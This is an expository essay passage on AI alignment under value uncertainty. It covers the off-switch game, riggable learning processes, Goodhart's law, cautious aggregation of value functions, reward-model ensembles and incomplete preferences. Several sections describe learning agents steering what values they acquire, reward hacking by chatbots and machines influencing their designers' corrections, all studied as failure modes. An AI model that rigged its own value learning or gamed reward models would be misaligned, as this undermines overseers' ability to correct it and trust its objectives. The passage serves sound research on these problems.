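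Carey invented his probabilities and losses, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures would occur. But they show that the guarantee in the off-switch game depends on the machine having correct beliefs, whereas people want an off switch partly in case its beliefs are wrong. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system. *Human Control* (2023) gives demanding conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what she has observed.

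### When the machine can influence what it learns

A machine that learns its values while acting may also be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever value function the parent names. Success is worth 10 under the banker function and 1 under the doctor function. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its value function by deciding which parent to ask.

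To rule this out, Armstrong and colleagues require that the machine's actions not affect the expected result of its learning. For each value function i,

E[later credence in vᵢ | policy π] = present credence in vᵢ, for every policy π.

They call a learning process that meets this condition *unriggable*, and they state the condition for the credence-weighted average of the value functions. The machine can still expect its credences to change, just as a fair coin toss will change a credence of 0.5 in heads to 0 or 1, but it can't push them in a direction it prefers.

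If a process is riggable, the machine may choose something that is worse under every candidate function. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets 9 rather than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that for any riggable process, the best policy does make one under some relabelling of the value functions.

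Even an unriggable learning process can give a machine a reason to change what it will value. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine is supposed to value winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it will value a win for its opponent. The two possible value functions are a win for white and a win for black, and the expected credence in each is one half whether or not the machine reverses the rule, so the process is unriggable. The machine still reverses the rule, because losing is easier than winning.

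Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment determines which value function is right, or at least the probability of each, and the machine's actions only help it discover facts about that environment. Armstrong's related remedy in the 2015 paper was to require the expected credences to stay the same conditional on every fact, such as which side the machine will play.

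The researchers compared the processes in a grid world where a simulated agent could walk to either parent, to some money (for a banker) or to a stethoscope (for a doctor). Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the father was closer than the mother. The ordinary learner adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. A second learner used a fixed standard, the answer the mother would give if asked. The table shows how both learners scored by that standard.

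| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true value | Value for the second learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

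In the first row, the ordinary learner walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict, because its values change only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids asking a question with an unfavorable answer. In the third row, the process is unriggable but influenceable, and the learner saves a few steps by asking a parent who may be wrong. The ordinary process is uninfluenceable only in the last row, where the two learners behave identically.

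An assistance game avoids these problems in principle, because the human's values are fixed before play begins and her behaviour is only evidence about them. An ideal machine would give little weight to an answer it got through pressure or a leading question. The problems return if the machine takes such answers at face value, so it needs an accurate model of how its behaviour affects what people tell it.

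The second learner's standard is an example of a more general remedy. We could tell a machine to follow the instructions that people would have written an hour from now if they had never switched it on. The machine would then gain nothing by tampering with the actual instructions. But it has to work out what would have happened, and the designers have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to keep correcting a machine's values may also be giving it a reason to influence their corrections.

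## Does uncertainty over value functions protect against optimising the wrong one?

A policy that has learned everything it can about people's values may still have to act with several candidate value functions. AI researchers disagree about whether this uncertainty makes it any safer than a policy that is certain of one slightly wrong function.

### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Suppose a university department rewards its staff for the number of papers they publish. Research may improve at first, but before long the staff are submitting many variations of the same paper. A value function that is nearly right can fail in the same way when a policy optimises it hard.

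In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a model of this problem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the right value function depends on several features of the world, while a simplified stand-in, the *proxy*, counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature leaves less for the others. Maximising the proxy then pushes every feature it omits down to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above that level, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Those resources could then raise a feature that the proxy counts, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum.

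In Neth's example, the features are happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below 0, and resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the right value is *x* + *y*, the best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A policy that counts only happiness produces 4.25 of it and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Neth concludes that maximising a proxy eventually does harm if some omitted feature matters so much that losing it entirely would be worse than the present situation, whatever happened to the other features.

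Chance errors can also mislead a policy, even when the proxy omits nothing. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 5, and the policy's estimate of each is 3 too high or 3 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest will almost certainly be 8, so a policy that picks the plan with the highest estimate will almost certainly overestimate that plan's value by 3.

The effect is stronger when some estimates are less reliable than others. A group at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, simulated this for its 2023 *AISC team report*. Extremely high estimates came mostly from the least reliable measurements, so plans with those estimates were worth little more than an average plan, and less than plans with moderately high estimates.

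### Armstrong's case for averaging

Stuart Armstrong argues that averaging over all plausible value functions avoids most of this harm. He begins with a case in which an extreme policy is correct, though it looks like a mistake. A robot on a row of three squares can stay where it is or move one square each turn. Function L gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and function R gives 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot has a credence of 50.1% in L and 49.9% in R. Averaging sends it to the left square forever, even though R is almost as likely to be right.

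Armstrong asks which rule we would choose before knowing which function will turn out likelier. If the robot walks back and forth, it scores on only one turn in four under either function, because it spends half its time in the middle. If it follows the likelier function, it has about an even chance of scoring on every turn, which is better in expectation whichever function is right. Averaging the functions and following the likelier one lead to the same choice here only because no square is good under both. If another square were worth 0.7 under L and 0.5 under R, a robot that averaged would go there instead, because the square's average would be 0.6.

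This defence assumes that the right function is as likely as any other to be favoured. Armstrong accepts that this assumption often fails. Human values are complicated, and a learning method biased towards simple explanations will give the right function less credence than simpler ones. An averaging policy also puts more effort into functions that are easy to satisfy, and he would correct this by normalising the functions.

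He thinks the robot's behaviour looks foolish mainly because real values have diminishing returns. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. Suppose *t* turns on one side are worth √*t*. Over 100 turns, ignoring the time it takes to cross, the robot does best by spending about 50 on each side. It then gets about 7.1 whichever function is right, compared with an average of 5.0 for staying on the left.

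How much protection this gives depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the credence in R is 1%, the square-root version gives the right-hand side about one turn in 9,800. If *t* turns are worth log *t* instead, the right-hand side gets one turn in 100. Diminishing returns reliably prevent neglect only if the value functions themselves make complete neglect extremely bad.

Armstrong also considers variables that may be essential, such as the existence of conscious beings. Suppose exactly two of ten variables are necessary for the world to have any value, but the policy has no information about which two. Losing any one of the ten then has a 20% chance of making everything worthless. An averaging policy will therefore preserve all ten unless giving one up makes everything else more than 25% better, in which case it will take the risk.

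### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, objects that an average of somewhat wrong functions is itself somewhat wrong. If each is dangerous to optimise hard, it isn't obvious why their average should be safe. Credences set the rate at which the policy trades one function against another, without reserving a share of the world for each.

Suppose an agent maximises expected value across ten candidate value functions, each with a credence of 0.1 and values from 0 to 1. A familiar plan is worth 0.8 under all ten. A wider search finds a strange plan that is worth 1 under nine and 0 under the tenth. The strange plan has an expected value of 0.9, so the agent adopts it, and if the tenth function is right, the result is the worst possible. Functions that fit the same evidence tend to agree about familiar plans and disagree about strange ones, so a more powerful search will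 find more plans like this.

The strange plan has a 90% chance of being perfect, so it is a good bet if the credences are reasonable and the values are on the right scale. If the tenth function rates the plan at −5, the plan's average drops to 0.4 and the policy rejects it, so a single function can block a plan that it rates as a catastrophe. Demski's point is that all these numbers need to be right, and averaging does nothing to ensure that they are. A policy's highest estimates could repeatedly turn out to be too high, and the policy might still not correct them if none of its hypotheses describes that pattern.

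The AI Safety Camp team's analysis partly supports both sides. If a policy's beliefs captured all the available information about values, maximising the average would not produce results systematically worse than expected, because the average would already allow for errors in the estimates. Real policies only approximate those beliefs, so the average they calculate is a proxy for the ideal one, and maximising it favours plans that their beliefs overrate. The *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. Adding probabilities over possible beliefs would only create a third level. The team hopes that averaging still reduces the harm by leaving a smaller gap between the proxy and the ideal, but its simulations don't establish by how much.

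### When a variable is missing

We can test both positions with an example involving happiness and beauty. Suppose the two matter equally, but an agent has a credence of only *w* in that view and puts the remaining 1 − *w* on the view that only happiness matters. If the agent averages over the two views, it maximises *x* + *wy*, where *x* is the amount of happiness and *y* is the amount of beauty.

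| Credence that beauty matters | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

As Armstrong claims, giving the right function even modest credence avoids much of the loss. But if that credence is below about 5%, the policy produces no beauty at all, just as if no candidate function had included it. If the world started with 3 units of each good, the policy makes things worse unless the right function has at least 25% credence. This fits Demski's claim that averaging is safe only when the right function has enough weight.

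Armstrong and Neth agree that considering several candidate value functions doesn't help if all of them omit a variable that matters. Armstrong concedes that if a machine's goals include only economic output and human survival, no combination of the two will make it take people's happiness into account. He wants machines to add new variables as they learn more about the world. Neth similarly argues that using several proxies at once doesn't help if none of them measures what matters.

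One reply is that uncertainty can protect us even if the right value function isn't among the candidates, as long as every plan that is unacceptable under the right function scores very badly under some candidate with enough credence. This condition is easier to meet than including the right function, but it is hard to check for plans that nobody has thought of.

Another approach is to optimise less. The *AISC team report* discusses *quantilizers*, which pick at random from, say, the best 10% of plans in some distribution instead of taking the single best plan. If the distribution describes what people would normally do, no kind of accident can become more than ten times as likely as it already was. This holds even when an important variable is missing. However, the policy gives up most of the benefit of finding an exceptionally good plan.

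### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Uncertainty helps only if the candidate value functions cover what the designer forgot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes generating such candidates by treating the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants, rather than as the definition of it.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has no lava in mind, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. The robot assumes that she chose a function that works well in the places where she expected to use it:

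P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(*k* × intended value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training),

where a larger *k* means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this into credences over intended rewards. The training environment contained no lava, so every possible attitude to lava fits the stated reward equally well, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It does learn something about grass, because a different attitude to grass would have called for different behaviour in training.

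Uncertainty alone doesn't keep a robot out of lava. Suppose it considers a square of lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward treats lava exactly as the literal reward does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot sample reward functions in proportion to its credences and plan for the worst of them.

Averaging could have worked with better starting credences. If the robot had believed that unfamiliar ground is more often deadly than valuable, and considered −100, 0 and 10 equally likely, the average would have been −30. Armstrong argues more generally that any good reason for caution is information about values or probabilities, and that a policy that includes it in the average can weigh it against other gains.

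The researchers tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. In some versions, the robot could identify lava or had two sensors that disagreed about it. In harder versions, it had only 50 raw measurements per square, or the output of a classifier with no category for lava. The cautious robots drove into lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. They did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

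The method was tested in small artificial worlds and has clear limits. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, and it can't be expected to do well unless one of its candidate reward functions is close to the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually need to ask its designer about doubtful cases.

### Rules between the mean and the minimum

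The worst-case rule, which takes the minimum over the candidates, ignores the credences. Other cautious rules use them:

- A *tail average* is the mean over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst half.
- A *variance penalty* subtracts a multiple of the variance across the value functions from the mean.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that connects several of these rules. Imagine an opponent who wants an option to look bad and can replace the policy's credences *p* with different ones, *q*. The opponent pays a penalty of β times the KL divergence between them, so large changes are expensive. If *r*ᵢ is the option's value under function *i*, its cautious score is the lowest total that the opponent can reach by choosing *q*:

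Σ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ + β Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

To find the minimum, let Z = E[exp(−*r*/β)], where E is the average using the original credences, and let *q*\*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(−*r*ᵢ/β)/Z. Taking logarithms gives *r*ᵢ = −β log(*q*\*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) − β log Z. If we substitute this into the total, it becomes

β Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*q*\*ᵢ) − β log Z.

The sum is the KL divergence of *q* from *q*\*, which is smallest when they are equal. The opponent therefore does best by choosing *q*\*, and the option's score is

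−β log E[exp(−*r*/β)].

For option A in the three-option example, with β = 5, the expectation is 0.6 × exp(−2) + 0.4 × exp(0), or about 0.48, so the score is about 3.7. The opponent has raised the credence in function 2, under which A is worthless, from 0.4 to 0.83.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

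When β is very large, the penalty for changing the credences is so high that the opponent leaves them alone, and the score is the mean. The penalty almost disappears when β is close to 0, so the opponent puts all the weight on the worst function and the score is the minimum.

For large β, the score is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, and exactly that if the values follow a bell curve. A has a variance of 24, so the approximation gives 3.6 with β = 5. With β = 1 it gives −6, which can't be right because A is worth at least 0 under both functions. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default, because a variance estimated from five reward models is already off by about 71%, and finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. If extreme values are common, they suggest a tail average, such as the average over the worst half of the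 credence, which is 2 for A and 0 for C.

All these rules pick B because it is worth 7 under both functions. If it were worth only 5, averaging would pick A and the minimum rule would pick B. The formula would switch from A to B as β fell below about 12.3.

For outcomes that are certain, this kind of caution is a form of averaging. It gives the same ranking as replacing each value *v* with −exp(−*v*/β) and taking the mean, because the score rises whenever that mean rises. This function has steeply diminishing returns. So Armstrong is right that an average can contain all the caution we need, for every β above 0, although somebody still has to choose β.

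Hahami and colleagues also show that a different derivation gives the formula β log E[exp(*r*/β)], which rewards uncertainty instead of penalising it. With β = 5, this formula scores A at 7.9, ahead of B. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify caution, but Goodhart's law does, because a policy that searches widely will tend to find the options that its value functions overrate.

### What reward-model ensembles achieved

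AI developers have tested these rules on *reward models*, which are reward functions fitted to people's votes on chatbot answers. A chatbot that optimises a reward model too hard produces answers that the model scores too highly, which is called *reward hacking*. To measure uncertainty, developers train a group of reward models for the same purpose, called an *ensemble*, and look at how much their scores differ.

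Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting conditions. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment, both supplying the training votes and scoring the final answers. In one test, a chatbot wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. Ensembles improved the result over single reward models by up to about 30%, or about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the votes. With the reversed votes, picking by the mean score eventually made the answers worse, but picking by the minimum score or with the variance penalty did not.

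When Coste and colleagues used the scores to train the chatbot, caution alone reduced reward hacking, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to eliminate reward hacking, and performance suffered.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using votes from real people. They compared ensembles whose members shared their *pretraining*, the general training on text that comes before the votes, with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In a test on summaries, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining. The mean usually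 did about as well as any other rule, and the minimum was generally worse.

The ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in the voting data were in list form, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers. In each case all the members scored the change as an improvement, so no rule based on their disagreement could have detected the mistake. This is another case of the missing-variable problem, because all five candidates leave out the same thing. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolate in the same way when answers differ greatly from their training data.

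One response is to measure how unusual an answer is instead of how much the models disagree about it. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. A small language model wrote 512 answers to each question, and the table shows how often the selected answer was correct.

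| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With fewer answers to choose from, the reward model alone had reached 79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3%, so adding more answers made its results worse, as Goodhart's law predicts. The penalty prevented most of this decline on GSM8K, the only test whose questions the network had trained on. But simply picking the most ordinary answer did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. Yu and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for avoiding unusual answers when the reward model is poor, and weaker evidence for combining its scores with a measure of uncertainty.

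*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that reduces the reward when an ensemble's estimates differ or when human ratings do. In grid worlds, this cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6%, with three simulated annotators providing the ratings. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is greatest, which is not true of the list-form answers.

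*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines models that first train on fixed data and then continue to learn from new answers. It finds that staying closer to the original model in the first stage can increase reward hacking in the second, when the model moves on to answers unlike those the reward models trained on. Developers usually assume that this caution makes the second stage safer.

### What caution costs

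A cautious policy gives up value whenever an unlikely danger it guards against turns out not to exist. Armstrong's extreme case has 10²⁴ variables, only one of which is essential. Taking the minimum over the candidate value functions treats every variable as essential, because each is essential under some candidate. If one of them has already failed, the policy will sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it.

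Low-credence functions can also dominate some of the softer rules. Suppose we add a third function to the three-option example, with a credence of 0.001, that values B at −100 and the other options at 0. We reduce the credence in function 1 to 0.599. B then has the following scores:

| Rule | Score of B |
|---|---|
| Mean | 6.9 |
| Average of the worst half | 6.8 |
| Mean minus a tenth of the variance | 5.7 |
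| Exponential formula, β = 5 | −65.5 |
| Minimum | −100 |

The first three rules still select B, but the exponential formula switches to A and the minimum rejects B. A tail average limits the influence of a very unlikely value function better than the exponential formula does. This is an advantage only if we think such a function should have little influence on the choice.

Caution also requires value functions to be comparable in more ways than averaging does. Averaging needs a common unit, but the zero points don't matter, because adding a constant to one function raises every option's average equally. Taking the minimum needs a common zero point as well as a common unit. If we add 20 to every value under function 2, the lowest value always comes from function 1, and the policy picks A instead of B. Reward models have this problem because only the differences in score between answers to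 the same question can be learned from votes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore adjusted the training to keep each model's scores centred near 0 before combining them.

A sensible zero point can make caution work much better. In the happiness-and-beauty example, the two candidates are *x* and *x* + *y*. The lower of these is always *x*, so the minimum ignores beauty. If we instead measure each function from a starting point where happiness and beauty are both 3, the policy keeps beauty at 3 and raises happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. This works without any credence in the right function, as long as that function is on the list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points for their robot and found that the robot's average behaviour in training worked best, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

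The last drawback is that a lottery can score higher than any of its prizes. A coin toss between A and C has an expected value of 5 under both functions, so with β = 5 the exponential formula gives it a score of 5, compared with 3.7 for A and 2.1 for C. The independence condition rules this out. A worst-case policy may favour randomising for the same reason.

Developers can avoid violating independence by scoring each outcome separately and then maximising the expected score, as in the reward-model experiments, which used cautious scores to train a chatbot. The coin toss then scores about 2.9, halfway between A and C. But the policy will now prefer a sure outcome worth 3 under both functions to a coin toss with an expected value of 5 under both, the same kind of conflict we met when trying to get round Harsanyi's theorem. Violating independence seems the less serious problem here, provided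 that the policy commits to the result of any coin it tosses.

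## What if no single distribution describes the uncertainty?

Nearly all the rules so far need credences, a common scale or both, and a decision-maker may have no defensible way to choose either. Someone who finds two moral theories plausible may have no evidence that supports a credence of 0.6 in the first rather than 0.4, and there may be no fact about how the theories' units compare. If she picks numbers anyway, those arbitrary numbers will determine her choices.

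### Ranking by unanimity

She can instead keep a set of value functions without weights. One option is then at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set. It is better if its expected value is also higher under at least one. When the functions rank two options differently, those options stay unranked, so her preferences are usually incomplete.

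In the three-option example, function 1 ranks A above B above C, and function 2 reverses the order, so unanimity ranks no two of the options. This stays true if we multiply function 2 by 10 or add 20 to all its values, because unanimity doesn't require a common unit or a common zero point. But any single function can block a ranking, so adding a far-fetched one to the set can remove rankings that hold under all the others, though it can't make a bad option win.

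Some positions lie between having no weights and having exact ones. Suppose she has a common scale and is confident only that the weight on function 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4 the averages of A, B and C are 4, 7 and 6, and at 0.6 they are 6, 7 and 4. B has the highest average throughout this range, so it now ranks above A and C, which remain unranked against each other.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, even as a standard of rationality. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives ordinary reasons why people fail to resolve a comparison, including unclear options and lack of time. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) answers that completeness doesn't require anyone to have compared everything in advance. A calculator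 can work out any sum on demand without storing them all. This deals with the lack of time but doesn't help when value functions conflict, because a procedure for ranking A against B would need weights on those functions, and the weights are missing.

### The multi-utility theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that unanimity is what remains of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without completeness. They keep transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. A ranking of lotteries meets these conditions exactly when there is a set U of value functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

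p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of p under u. If one function is enough, we are back at the original theorem.

To see why this works, we can treat moving from q to p as a change in the probabilities of the outcomes. Independence implies that whether the move is acceptable depends only on this change, not on the lottery we start from. An acceptable change stays acceptable when we shrink it or combine it with another acceptable change. The acceptable changes therefore form a cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the region on one side of each of a collection of flat surfaces. Each surface corresponds to a value function, and a change lies on the right side when it doesn't lower that function's expected value.

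The set U is not unique. Dubra and colleagues show that we can rescale its members, add constants to them, or put weighted sums of them into the set without changing the ranking. For example, we could add the 60–40 average of functions 1 and 2. Aumann had looked for a single function that preserves every strict ranking, and under these conditions one always exists. But it loses the information about which options were left unranked. The 60–40 average places B above A, even though the original ranking does not rank A and B against each other.

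A ranking with gaps doesn't determine a choice. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for which options to accept. The first accepts any option that no other option beats under every function, so it accepts A, B and C. The second accepts any option that is best under at least one function, so it accepts only A and C. If we add the 60–40 average to the set of functions, the second rule also accepts B, although the ranking hasn't changed. Anyone who uses the second rule should therefore include all the weighted averages from the start, so that the answer doesn't depend on how they wrote down the set.

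### A lottery between unranked options

Unanimity can rank a lottery against another option even when it doesn't rank the prizes. A coin toss between A and C has an expected value of 5 under both functions, and B is worth 7 under both, so B is better than the toss. The same holds for any lottery between A and C in which the chance of A is from 30% to 70%.

Lederman objects that this violates a condition he calls *Negative Dominance*: if one lottery is better than another, some outcome of the first must be better than some outcome of the second. B is better than neither A nor C, yet it beats the coin toss between them. In his example, a shopper has no preference between keeping her fruit and making either of two trades, two oranges for four apples or two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between the trades gains her one apple and one orange on average, and she would like that gain. But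 she will get the result of only one trade, and she prefers neither result to what she has.

Lederman proves that when preferences have gaps of this kind, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, and he constructs a consistent theory that gives up independence. When the uncertainty is about values, giving up Negative Dominance seems better, because B has the higher expected value whichever function is right. The shopper's case is less clear, because both fruits may matter to her and neither is a hypothesis about what she wants.

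### Telling a gap from a tie

Someone who has no preference between two options may consider them equally good, or may have a gap in her ranking. Philosophers distinguish the two cases by improving one option slightly. Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) gives an example of each. A person indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. If she considered the egg and the album equally good, she would prefer the egg with the dollar.

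We can also measure how wide a gap is. In the three-option example, A would have to gain 7 under both functions to become better than B, whereas B would have to gain only 3 to become better than A.

The test assumes transitivity. Suppose A ties with B, and B ties with the improved A. Transitivity then implies that A ties with the improved A, yet the improved A is better. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone committed to completeness could accept this and reject transitivity instead. In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens derive the exact conditions under which such tests reveal a gap, and argue that a gap need not make rational choice impossible.

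Limited perception can produce the same result. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a coffee drinker can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. She has no preference between a cup with one lump and one with two, and still has none after we improve the first cup to three lumps. Yet she has only one value function, sweetness. Benavoli and colleagues therefore distinguish limited perception from conflict between value functions. Limited perception hides only small differences in value, while a conflict can leave a pair unranked however large the differences are.

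### When people must choose anyway

The annotators who compare chatbot answers usually have to pick one of the two. Benavoli and colleagues analyse what happens when a fully rational person with two value functions has to pick between options she can't rank. They suppose that she averages the functions with a weight w on the first, but that w varies a little from one choice to the next around a mean of t. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in value between x and y under the two functions. Then

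P(x over y) ≈ Φ((t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|)),

where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability, as in Thurstone's model, and τ is the standard deviation of the weight. The numerator is the average difference in value. The denominator plays the role of random error, but it depends on how much the functions disagree about the pair.

Suppose t is 0.6 and τ is 0.1, and let D be an option worth 6 under both functions.

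| Choice | Difference under function 1 | Difference under function 2 | Average difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −3 | 7 | 1 | 84% |
| A over C | 10 | −10 | 2 | 84% |
| B over D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A model with one value function and a constant amount of error can't fit these figures, because it would assign the same probability to both pairs with an average difference of 1 and a higher probability to the pair with a difference of 2. If a developer fits it anyway, a rational person will look careless on the questions where her values conflict.

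A random utility model fits, since each weight gives a different value function. But it describes the person's values as fluctuating around a 60–40 average, when the fluctuation only shows how she chooses between options she can't compare. Someone else might make the same choices by habit. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites psychological evidence that preferences shift systematically with the way options are presented, which random variation around a complete ranking would not explain. Forced choices can even form a cycle when the underlying preferences are transitive but incomplete, as *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes. In the three-option example, the unanimous ranking doesn't prevent a person from picking A over B, B over C and C over A.

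This matters in the signalling game, where a machine that is certain of the human's values never defers to someone who appears to make errors. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and having the machine learn several value functions. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never worse than acting or doing nothing. This guarantee is limited, because deferring may still be incomparable with those alternatives, in which case the machine needs some further reason to defer.

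### Impossibility theorems as bounds on uncertainty

Sometimes no complete ranking fits everything people believe about value. In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems of this kind. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses one that leads to a cycle of four populations:

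1. The first consists of 100 people with excellent lives.
2. The second has the same 100 people slightly better off, plus a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Adding worthwhile lives while improving the others doesn't make things worse, so it is at least as good as the first.
3. In the third, the same number of people all have lives slightly better than those of the worst off in the second. If the huge number is large enough, equality makes this at least as good.
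4. In the fourth, everybody is slightly better off than in the third, so it is better.

But the lives in the fourth population are still barely worth living, and many people think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. If the first population is that good, the rankings form a cycle.

Eckersley draws two conclusions. If we respond by leaving some comparisons unranked, we must leave at least two, because if only one were unranked, the other three would settle it by transitivity. If we instead spread credence over complete rankings, each ranking has to violate at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a probability of 1/4 or more of being violated, and for a cycle of n steps the bound is 1/n. We can reach the 1/4 bound by giving equal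 credence to four rankings that each violate a different principle.

The bound is compatible with certainty. A philosopher who is sure that the fourth population is better than the first satisfies it by violating one principle with probability 1 and the others with probability 0. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a commitment into a high-stakes system while people disagree about which principle to give up. That is a reasonable view about politics and design, but it is an extra premise. The argument also treats all violations as equally serious, and he suggests that weighting them by severity might be better.

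A distribution over rankings doesn't avoid the problem by itself either. If each ranking comes with values and the policy averages them, the result is one complete ranking, which is certain to violate a principle. If the policy instead picks whichever population in each pair is more likely to be better, then with four equally likely rankings it follows every step of the cycle with 75% confidence. Eckersley considers rules that do neither, such as acting only when the best option leads by some margin and otherwise asking for supervision. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives usually won't try to disempower others.

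### Trading down through a gap

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to give up value and get nothing in return. Let A⁻ be a version of A that is worth 0.1 less under both functions. An agent that owns A is offered B in exchange, and then A⁻ in exchange for B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept the first trade, and it doesn't prefer B to A⁻, so it may accept the second. It ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A. The cycles that come from redrawing a value function cause similar losses, but here the agent's preferences never change.

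The agent may accept these trades but doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that the agent prevent the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent refuses A⁻. Since it doesn't prefer A⁻ to B, refusing doesn't leave it worse off by its own preferences.

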